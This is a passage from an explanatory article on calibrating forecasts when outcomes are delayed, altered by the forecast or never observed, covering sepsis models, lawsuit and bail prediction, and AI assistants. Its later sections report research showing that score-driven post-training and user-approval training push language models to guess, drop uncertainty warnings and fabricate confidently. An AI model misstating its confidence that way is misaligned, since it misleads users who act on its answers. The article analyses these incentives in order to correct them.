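so P₀(x) = P₁(x). One group's treatment has changed, and the frequency of the event in that group has not, so the treatment must make no difference to it. Conversely, if the new treatment policy prevents deaths, the original predictions will be too high afterwards.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated at both times is useless for treatment decisions. That goes a little too far, because the theorem concerns only the predicted event. If radiotherapy did nothing for survival in one group and the centre stopped giving it to them, the survival predictions would stay calibrated, but the patients would avoid the side effects.

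The theorem also assumes that nothing else changes. If withdrawing treatment added 15 deaths per 100 patients while better nursing prevented 15, the death rate would stay at 70% and the model would look calibrated. Benefits for some patients could also cancel harm to others with the same predicted risk. So stable calibration doesn't prove that a model is harmless. Missing data or ordinary drift could also cause poor calibration after deployment, so poor calibration doesn't prove that the model is beneficial.

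Changes in the AUC are just as ambiguous unless the operator knows how the hospital treated patients before. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' setting, only one group's treatment changes, so the direction of the AUC shows whether that group did better or worse:

| Treatment before | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Low-risk patients only | Harm | Benefit |
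| No one | Low-risk patients only | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk patients only | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High-risk patients only | Harm | Benefit |

The invented hospital belongs in the top row, and a successful sepsis alarm in the bottom one. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' calculations, harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 even without extreme treatment effects. They recommend the table only for finding out afterwards whether a model did harm. The table doesn't cover hospitals where treatment already varied between patients, which is most hospitals.

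They also suggest that this reasoning changes how to interpret a well-known test of the Epic Sepsis Model. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that in this test, at a large academic centre, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Successful treatment could in principle explain part of the low AUC, but other evidence makes it unlikely to be the main reason. The model did much worse on data from before doctors suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* also reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and alerts that staff ignore can't have prevented many cases.

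### How to check a model that changes treatment

Before deployment, a hospital can run the model silently, storing its predictions without showing them to anyone who treats the patients. The predictions then can't affect the outcomes, so the reliability table measures calibration under the hospital's usual care. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that such a test needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the event, or without it if that group is smaller. At a kidney injury rate of 6.2%, 100 cases would take about 1,600 admissions.

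Silent running can't show how doctors will respond to the predictions or whether patients will benefit. Its results also become outdated as drift continues and once doctors start to act on the model. If the model seems accurate, the hospital has an ethical problem because it is withholding warnings that might help.

Another option is to include the treatment in the prediction, for example "60% risk of shock without early treatment, 30% with it". Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. A doctor can see the expected benefit from the two numbers, and the operator compares each number only with patients who were treated that way. In the sepsis example, the 30% frequency among treated patients would confirm the second prediction and would not count as evidence against the first.

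The difficulty is that doctors don't choose treatments at random. Suppose 100 patients are severely ill and 100 mildly ill. Doctors leave 20 of the severe cases untreated, and 16 of those go into shock. They leave 80 of the mild cases untreated, and 16 of those go into shock too. The raw frequency among untreated patients is 32 out of 100, or 32%, but this group contains too few severe cases. Inverse probability weighting corrects the imbalance by dividing each patient's weight by the probability of receiving the treatment they got. Each severe case counts as 1/0.2 = 5 patients and each mild case as 1/0.8 = 1.25, which gives

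(16 × 5 + 16 × 1.25) / 200 = 50%

This is the risk patients would have faced if doctors had treated nobody. The method works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If doctors also noticed that some patients looked grey and confused, and nobody wrote it down, the estimate will be wrong. The method fails completely if doctors treat every severe case, because there are no untreated severe cases to weight. In the ECMO example, the treated cases are missing instead. Once the hospital excludes all transplant patients from ECMO, its own data can't show how they would do with it.

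Randomisation removes the need to know why doctors chose a treatment. A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns some doctors, wards or hospitals to receive the model's predictions. For the others, the model runs silently, making predictions that doctors don't see, so it doesn't influence their patients' outcomes. Comparing patients' outcomes between the two arms shows whether access to the model helped, and comparing predictions with outcomes in the silent arm shows whether the model is still calibrated under usual care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to use.

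Such trials need many patients, because those in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With 20 hospitals of 500 patients each and a correlation of just 0.01 between patients in the same hospital, the 10,000 patients are equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones, according to the formula for forecasts that share an outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date, and that the results may not apply to hospitals with different patients.

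Hospitals can also judge a model by what happens to patients, whether or not its predictions are calibrated. A sepsis model that predicts a 60% risk when the true risk is 40% can still save lives if it directs doctors to the right patients. But without randomisation, it is hard to tell whether the model caused any improvement. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, discusses two sepsis studies with encouraging results. One found 18.7% lower mortality among patients whose alerts staff had confirmed within three hours than among other patients with alerts. The review rates this study at serious risk of bias, since staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients who are more obviously ill.

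The other study found 17% lower mortality after a hospital introduced a deep learning model. The researchers compared actual deaths with an estimate of how many would have occurred without the model, adjusted for the mix and number of patients, the season and long-term trends. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the difference could still be due to something else that changed at the same time, such as a new antibiotic policy.

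## Law, where many outcomes are never observed

A hospital can at least see what happened to the patients it treated. In law, the event that a model predicts may never get the chance to happen, because the parties settle, a judge keeps the defendant in jail, or nobody sues. How much feedback a legal AI system gets depends on which of three jobs it does:

| Use | Typical prediction | What the operator observes | When |
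|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation forecasting | The plaintiff will win this lawsuit | A judgment, dismissal or settlement in most cases | After months or years |
| Pretrial risk assessment | This defendant will miss court if released | Attendance, for released defendants only | By the court date |
| Advice and drafting | A court would enforce this clause | Usually nothing | Years later, if ever |

### Forecasting how a lawsuit ends

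The largest test so far covers 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in federal and state courts across 12 US states. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) built a model that issues a new forecast at each filing or court order, giving the probabilities that the plaintiff wins, the plaintiff loses, or the parties settle. Its most useful inputs are the results of earlier cases with similar documents. The researchers trained it on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. They removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed from that day on, so the model could not read the outcome.

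The outcome the model rated most likely was correct for 61% of the test documents, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement. When the model gave a win more than a 90% probability, the plaintiff won 97% of the time, and when it gave a loss more than 90%, the plaintiff lost 95% of the time. But only about one document in twenty received such a confident forecast. Accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers trained the model on some states and tested it on others.

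These figures show how accuracy varies with confidence, but they don't fully test calibration. They fill in only the top row of a reliability table for wins and of another for losses, and accuracy can't fill in the lower rows. Suppose the model gives each of 100 cases a 50% chance of settlement, 30% of a loss and 20% of a win. If 50 cases settle, 30 are lost and 20 are won, its accuracy is 50%. Its accuracy is also 50% if 50 settle and the other 50 are lost, even though the model gave every plaintiff a 20% chance of winning and none won.

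The 143,444 test documents come from only 20,545 cases, so about seven forecasts share each outcome.

### When the settlement rate changes

Settlements made up 34% of all cases but 45% of the later test documents. The two figures count different things, and settled cases may simply produce more documents than others. But a real change of that size would harm calibration. Suppose settlements rose from 34% to 45% of cases, while the documents in settled cases, and those in other cases, looked the same as before. A model trained on the older cases would then set the odds of settlement too low by a factor of

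(0.45/0.55) / (0.34/0.66) ≈ 1.59

Its 20% forecasts should be 28%, its 50% forecasts 61%, and its 80% forecasts 86%. Discrimination would not get worse, and an operator who knew the new settlement rate could correct every forecast with a single factor applied to the odds. This correction would no longer work if the kind of case that settles had also changed, for example because insurers had started paying small sums to end weak claims.

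The new rate takes time to measure. A recently filed case has an outcome only if it ended quickly, and Lera and colleagues found that longer cases are harder to predict from their first filing. The first outcomes from a new year's filings will therefore include too many cases that were easy to predict.

Some recorded outcomes are also wrong. Many parties settle privately and tell the court only that the plaintiff is dropping the case. Lera and colleagues had to count these cases as losses. They cite an earlier estimate that about two-thirds of cases in two federal districts settled. If that rate applied to their sample, about three-quarters of the recorded losses would be settlements. A plaintiff told they have a 95% risk of losing might abandon a claim that the defendant would have paid to settle.

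### What the court would have ruled

A settlement resolves a forecast of how a case will end, but not a forecast of who would win at trial. Clients need the trial forecast to decide whether to accept an offer.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 why the cases that do reach trial are a poor guide to the others. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial costs each side $15,000. A plaintiff who expects to win with 70% probability values the trial at $55,000 after costs. If the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 50%, they expect to pay $65,000 including costs, and any settlement between the two amounts suits both sides. If the defendant puts it at 30%, they expect to pay only $45,000, and no settlement does. In general, the parties go to trial when

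(p₁ − p₂) × J > C

Here p₁ and p₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, J is the amount at stake, and C is the total cost that a settlement would save. The two sides' estimates are most likely to differ this much in close cases.

Settlements can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 plaintiffs a 70% chance of winning at trial, and 900 of them settle. The other 100 cases go to trial, often because the defendant has strong evidence that doesn't appear in the filings, and only 50 of these plaintiffs win. If the operator then lowers the model's forecasts to 50%, future plaintiffs like the 900 who settled may settle for too little. Forecasts that both sides can read may also change which cases settle, much as a sepsis alarm changes which patients go into shock.

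Courts also decide cases that aren't close. In Lera and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the documents with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty, then fell to about a third for the least certain forecasts. Defendants who are almost sure to lose may not contest the case, so it ends in a judgment without a real dispute. Part of the pattern is an artefact, however, because the model's most certain forecasts are mostly of wins or losses.

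### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking lawyers to forecast the client's result instead of the court's ruling. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked US lawyers to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. The lawyers named the minimum result they would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. Either a settlement or a verdict could resolve the forecast, which mattered because 59% of the cases settled and only 31% went to trial.

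The 481 lawyers in the final sample were 64% confident on average and achieved their goals in 57% of cases. That gap understates their errors because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less were on average 27% confident but succeeded 48% of the time. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% were on average 81% confident but succeeded 63% of the time. Estimates between 46% and 65% were fairly well calibrated.

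Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were about as overconfident as those with less experience, although they must have seen many more cases end. Listing reasons they might fail didn't reduce lawyers' overconfidence either. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers may take harder cases, and that lawyers need to appear confident to attract clients.

Another possible reason is that lawyers misjudge their own results. When the researchers later asked them whether they had achieved their goals, without reminding them of those goals, 66% said yes. An operator who relied on these reports would have concluded that the lawyers were almost perfectly calibrated. The 57% figure comes from comparing each result with the goal the lawyer stated at the start.

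The analysis excluded 331 of the 859 lawyers who made a forecast because their trials were postponed beyond the end of the study. If slow cases are harder to predict, as Lera and colleagues found, the remaining cases may make lawyers look better calibrated than they are.

### The Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court rules on nearly every case it hears, usually within months, so settlement removes few outcomes. For *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on the court's 2010 to 2023 terms to forecast each justice's vote from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument. In the 2024 term, the model predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases correctly. A website that pools people's predictions did better on votes, at about 80%, but worse on cases, at 76%, which is about three fewer correct out of 56.

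Stiglitz also measured calibration, which earlier studies of Supreme Court forecasts apparently had not done. The last row of the table is calculated from the number of votes and cases that went each way:

| | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 501 | 56 |
| ECE | 0.058 (ten bins) | 0.09 (three bins) |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Brier score of a constant base-rate forecast | 0.23 | 0.20 |

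The model beats the constant forecast on both case outcomes and individual votes. Its Brier score is lower for cases, but its margin over the constant forecast is smaller. Case outcomes are easier to guess because the court reversed the lower court in 73% of cases, while 65% of individual votes were for reversal.

Neither ECE is clear evidence of miscalibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 on 500 independent votes and about 0.08 on 56 cases in three bins. Justices who hear the same case don't vote independently (23 decisions were unanimous), so the model's ECE on their votes would tend to be higher than 0.05. At 56 cases a year, collecting 900 case outcomes would take 16 years, and by then some of the justices would probably have left.

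Stiglitz used the forecasts to test Priest and Klein's theory, which in its simplest form implies that litigated cases are close to even bets. The average forecast probability of reversal was 65%, and few cases looked like sure losses for either side. Stiglitz concludes that this largely supports the theory, because the court prefers to take cases it may want to reverse. But an underconfident model would also produce few extreme forecasts. Every forecast made with at least 75% confidence was correct, which hints that some cases were less close than the forecasts suggested.

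*Predicting the Court*, a study of other language models, found that much of their accuracy in predicting individual justices came from relying on the court's usual ideological divisions rather than analyzing the case. The models predicted such divisions too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the court decided on narrow technical grounds.

Outcomes from one judge may not help to calibrate forecasts about another. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) compared models trained on single judges with a general model, using 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. The single-judge models predicted better despite far less training data, but did not transfer to other judges. If one judge grants a type of request 80% of the time and another 40%, a general forecast of 60% can be calibrated across the court but wrong by 20 points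 for every family. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because French law gives judges unusual freedom in these cases. Lera and colleagues also found that information about judges added little once the model had the case documents and similar earlier cases.

### Bail and selective labels

Before a criminal trial, a judge decides whether the defendant waits at home or in jail. A risk model can estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court if released, but that outcome is observed only for defendants who are released. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses bail to illustrate this kind of missing data, which it calls selective labels. No later test can show whether a jailed defendant would have missed court, whereas a clinic could in principle X-ray patients its doctors had sent home.

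Suppose a model gives 1,000 defendants a 20% risk of failing to appear. Judges release 600 of them, and 15% of those, or 90 people, miss court. If none of the 400 jailed defendants would have missed court, the rate for all 1,000 would be 9%. If all of them would have, it would be 49%. With r for the share released and f for the share of released defendants who miss court, the limits are

lowest rate = r × f = 0.6 × 0.15 = 9%

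highest rate = r × f + (1 − r) = 9% + 40% = 49%

The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the defendants are in jail. It would be just as wide with a million defendants, because more data of the same kind only makes the 15% estimate more precise.

The model's 20% prediction is correct if 110 of the 400 jailed defendants (27.5%) would have missed court, which is plausible if judges noticed warning signs that the model lacked. A reliability table for the released defendants would still make the model appear to overestimate the risk, because only 15% of them missed court. If the jailed defendants were at least as risky as the released ones, the lowest possible rate rises to 15%. Even this assumption could be wrong, because judges may jail people for other reasons, such as the seriousness of the charge. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*,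 also found that judges respond to noise as if it were useful information.

### What lenient judges reveal

Some judges release many more people than others, and this can narrow the range. Suppose the court assigned the 1,000 defendants at random to two judges:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 |
| Released | 450 | 150 |
| Missed court | 72 | 18 |
| Possible rate for all 500 | 14.4% to 24.4% | 3.6% to 73.6% |

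As before, the judges released 600 people in total, and 90 of them missed court. Random assignment means the two groups should have the same underlying risk, so the rate must lie within both ranges. The lenient judge's range is narrower, and it reduces the possible rates from 9–49% to about 14–24%. Allowing two standard errors for chance differences between the groups widens this to about 11–28%.

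This reasoning assumes that defendants are assigned to judges at random, or close to it, and that a judge affects attendance only through the decision to release or jail. A court that sends the most dangerous defendants to its strictest judge would violate the first assumption. The second would fail if the lenient judge's staff also sent text reminders before each hearing, because fewer of that judge's defendants would miss court and the range would be too low for everyone else.

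A third assumption, that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases, allows a more precise estimate. Under this assumption, for every 100 defendants the lenient judge releases an extra 60, who account for 10.8 more missed appearances, a rate of 18%. The 30 whom both judges would release have a rate of 12%. Risk seems to rise as judges release more people, so the last 10, whom even the lenient judge jails, probably have a rate above 18%. Their rate would have to be 56% for the model's 20% to be exactly right, and the data can't show whether it is.

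Lakkaraju and colleagues use a method called contraction, which compares a model with judges by using differences in the judges' leniency. In this example, the researcher would start with the 450 defendants the lenient judge released and have the model jail the 300 it rates riskiest. That leaves 150, as many as the strict judge released, and the researcher knows whether each of them appeared in court. If fewer than 18 did not, the model chose better than the strict judge. The method can't test a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does.

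Kleinberg and colleagues also relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In their simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. These gains depend on ranking defendants correctly, so they would not show that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

Differences in leniency don't help where all judges agree. If every judge jails people with a certain charge and record, there are no outcomes for them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding the experts' unanimous decisions to the training data as though they were outcomes. This is reasonable if the experts agree because of their expertise, but it can teach the model a prejudice they share. A reliability table that includes these cases partly measures the model's agreement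 with judges.

Methods for evaluating AI systems on data filtered by human decisions are still improving. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a set of statistical tools for this by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, and a test of them in a real criminal justice setting. Random audits, which release some defendants by lottery, would supply the missing outcomes directly but could reduce public safety.

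### Advice and clauses that no court tests

An AI system that drafts contracts may state a 90% chance that a court would enforce a clause barring an employee from joining a competitor. A court may never rule on the clause, because the employee may never want to leave or the employer may decide not to sue. The lack of a dispute isn't evidence that the clause is valid, since an employee who wrongly believes it is may turn down competitors' offers for years.

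Suppose 1,000 such clauses lead to five court rulings in ten years, and judges enforce three of the clauses. By the same calculation as for bail, the share that courts would have enforced could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.8%. The five disputes are also unlikely to be typical, since parties have more reason to fight over a doubtful clause than over a plainly valid one. There is no counterpart to the lenient judge either, because hardly any employers take every clause to court.

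Law firms can ask an experienced lawyer to review the system's advice within a day, but the review is a proxy outcome. The reviewer can catch a repealed statute or a misquoted case. If the system is 90% confident of how a court will rule, though, the reviewer can only compare that with another forecast, and lawyers tend to be overconfident when they are most sure.

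## General assistants and coding agents

People bring almost any request to a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, so the feedback ranges from a test result within seconds to nothing at all:

| Request | What comes back | When |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function | The code runs or fails, and passes its tests or doesn't | Seconds |
| Change a shared codebase | Maintainers merge or reject the change, and may later revert it | Days to months |
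| Answer a factual question | Nothing, unless somebody looks up the answer | At any time |
| Give advice about a job or a symptom | Usually nothing, because the user acts on it elsewhere | Rarely, if ever |
| Judge which of two poems is better | The user's opinion | At once |

Factual questions are the easiest to check because the outcome already exists and the model's answer can't change it. A developer can also avoid selective labels by drawing a random sample of questions and looking up the answers. Researchers therefore mostly test language models on questions with an answer key, and their results may not hold for advice.

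Even a careful checker cannot detect some mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Calibration has no meaning for poems until somebody defines an event to predict, such as "most subscribers to this magazine will prefer the first poem".

### Reading a model's confidence

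A language model writes text, so a tester needs a way to get the model's probability that its answer is right. One way is to read the probabilities the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If a question has lettered options, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in option B. Free-form answers are harder because the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". The tester can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true".

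The tester can also ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, but the question must specify what the percentage refers to. For example, a biography with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, has only a 36% chance of being entirely right.

Another option is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates, which showed that it was guessing. But when they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least half of its answers agreed on a wrong number.

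Whichever method the tester uses, the result is a forecast that the answer is right, so the usual scores for forecasts apply. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured one model's confidence in several ways. The model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both from many of the questions. The model got 63% of the questions right.

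| Source of the confidence | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Separate model trained on right and wrong answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The token probabilities separated right from wrong answers best, but they were almost as badly calibrated as the stated percentages. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the words of that answer are almost certain by the time it writes them. An operator with enough outcomes could recalibrate the token probabilities. Recalibrating the stated percentages wouldn't make them useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, because their AUC of 0.50 is no better than chance.

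### How post-training damages calibration

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that three early language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were poorly calibrated when answering questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

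Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model trained on trivia was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On a story completion task, its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always forecasting 50%. Training on several kinds of task, including story completion, lowered the score to 0.108.

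Base models get unusually good outcome feedback. In pretraining, each prediction is scored on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is a proper scoring rule, and every prediction resolves immediately. Kalai and colleagues show that if systematically raising or lowering the model's probabilities would improve the score, further training should make that change.

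In post-training, developers reward answers that people prefer or that match an answer key. A model can earn these rewards without giving honest probabilities. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training made it significantly less so.

The damage can be easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked very overconfident, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. A higher temperature moves the model's probabilities closer together. With two options, this raises the odds to the power 1/2.5, so 95% becomes 76% and 99% becomes 86%. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that this can't fix. A developer who still has the base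 model can also use it to correct the tuned version.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proves that a well-calibrated base model must make up some kinds of fact. If the model has no information about a person's birthday, for example, it gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. When it has to continue the sentence "Her birthday is", it writes one of those dates and is almost always wrong. Post-training could remedy this by teaching the model to write "I don't know" or to add a low confidence percentage to its answer.

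### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often teaches models to guess rather than admit uncertainty, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better than abstaining. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. Internet search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever the search finds nothing.

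They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 50% a mistake costs one point, and with a target of 90% it costs nine. Trying several targets also gives a rough reading of the model's confidence. If the model answers a question at a target of 50% but declines at 90%, its confidence should lie between the two, and the tester can check whether its accuracy does too.

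The mathematics describes a test-taker who maximises the score, so it explains the behaviour of real models only to the extent that developers train models on such scores or use them to choose between models. Kalai and colleagues did not test this with a training experiment. Damani and colleagues trained a model with one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Its accuracy was 63%, but its stated percentages were useless, as the table above shows. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE and a Brier score equal to its share of wrong answers, 0.37, and this model scored 0.37 on both.

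### Why a guessing rate doesn't measure calibration

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a company that tests AI models, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

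rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

This is a guessing rate. It shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it didn't give a right one. Two results from autumn 2026 show how much it can differ from accuracy. The shares of wrong and declined answers, Carbon's share of right answers and Fable's guessing rate are calculated from the published scores, so they are approximate:

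| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable answered more questions correctly, but Carbon had the higher net score because it declined far more of the questions it would have got wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest guessing rate, at 4%.

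Developers can greatly change a model's guessing rate with little change in its accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. Artificial Analysis had revised the questions between the two reports, so the increase may not be real.

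None of these figures measures calibration, because the formula doesn't use stated probabilities. A model that guesses often and labels each guess "30% sure" could be perfectly calibrated. The rate can also penalise an accurate model. One that gets 95 of 100 questions right and the other five wrong has a guessing rate of 100%.

A perfectly calibrated model can have a high guessing rate even if it declines whenever it should. Suppose it is 90% sure of its answers to 50 questions, 60% sure for 30 and 20% sure for the other 20. To maximise its net score, it should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. It then answers 80 questions and gets 63 right and 17 wrong, for a net score of 46. Its guessing rate is 46%, because it answered 17 of the 37 questions it didn't get right. If it also declined the questions on which it is 60% sure, its guessing rate would fall to 9% and its net score to 40,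 with no change in its calibration.

The rate is still useful to someone who wants an assistant that seldom makes things up. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its overall index of model ability in October, giving accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. This prominent ranking now penalises wrong guesses, although models don't have to give a probability.

### Rewarding calibration as well as correctness

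Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the model has to state its confidence q honestly. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

The first term rewards correctness and the second is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [(p − q)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (p − q)²

The average reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

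Training on world events can use the Brier penalty alone because the question fixes the event. An assistant chooses its own answer, and it can make its forecast easy by choosing a bad one. Suppose its best answer is 60% likely to be right. The table compares the average reward for giving that answer honestly with the reward for writing obvious nonsense and stating 0%:

| Reward | Best answer, stated at 60% | Nonsense, stated at 0% |
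|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.07 | 0 |

With the Brier penalty alone, a nonsense answer scores higher than a good one. The logarithmic score has the same problem here even with the correctness term, because it penalizes honest uncertainty more. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score if the correctness term has enough weight.

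They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the old and new rewards, first on the two-paragraph questions and then, in a separate experiment, on mathematics. They also tested each version on several kinds of question that it had not trained on:

| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (two-paragraph questions) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
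| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy on the training task and greatly improved calibration. Ordinary training on correctness also lowered the ECE on that task, but mainly because the model was right more often while still being nearly always certain. The model trained this way on two-paragraph questions hardly improved in accuracy on other tasks, and its ECE on them got worse.

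Much of the improvement on the two-paragraph questions came from correcting the overall level of confidence. If the model trained on correctness alone had assigned 63% confidence to every answer, its Brier score would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.23. The new reward lowered the score to 0.21, so the model also learned a little about which answers were doubtful. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to reason about its uncertainty before giving a percentage only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

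The average gap on unfamiliar tasks is still large, at 21 to 25 points. The trained model can also still give high confidence to contradictory answers. A short warm-up with 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis further improved the mathematics model's calibration, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%. All these experiments used one fairly small model and questions with an answer key, so they can't show whether the benefit would extend to advice.

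### Testing models against exact probabilities

ProbabilityBench, which Dai and colleagues released in October 2026, simulates events so that models' probability estimates can be compared with exact probabilities. In one of its three simulated worlds, software invents a scientific paper, decides by fixed rules whether a committee accepts it, and describes the paper in a memo that omits some relevant facts. The researchers can calculate the exact probability of acceptance given the memo. The other two worlds concern companies that may default on their debts and AI workers that may be leaking a secret.

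Dai and colleagues gave each of 16 models 25 earlier memos with known outcomes, from which the models had to learn the rules. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a model's average extra logarithmic penalty compared with a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so a perfect score is zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence for papers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Cheaper models built to return a probability instead of text were usually better value, and more expensive models didn't always give better probabilities.

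Adding more past outcomes to a prompt did not always improve a model's probabilities either. As the number of examples about papers rose from zero to 50, the divergence of Jev, one of the models built to return probabilities, fell from 0.248 to 0.203. The divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small general model, rose from 0.199 to 0.411, which is worse than the roughly 0.36 it would have scored by always forecasting the acceptance rate of 24%. Luna's results varied a lot between worlds and samples, however, and its forecasts of company defaults did improve with more examples.

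Fixed rules and template memos are simpler than real cases. The benchmark also tests how well a model learns probabilities from examples, which is different from how well it can judge its own answers about history or medicine.

### User approval

When no answer key exists, developers often settle for a proxy outcome. The most plentiful is user approval, such as a thumbs-up. But users usually judge an answer when they read it, before they have acted on it, and someone who asked because they didn't know the answer will have trouble spotting a mistake.

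Suppose a model's answer is 60% likely to be right, and the model can give it with or without the words "I'm only 60% sure". If users approve of the answer 65% of the time with the warning and 80% of the time without it, training on approval will remove the warning without making any answer more accurate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues more generally that rewarding confidence and length pushes a model towards detailed fabrication.

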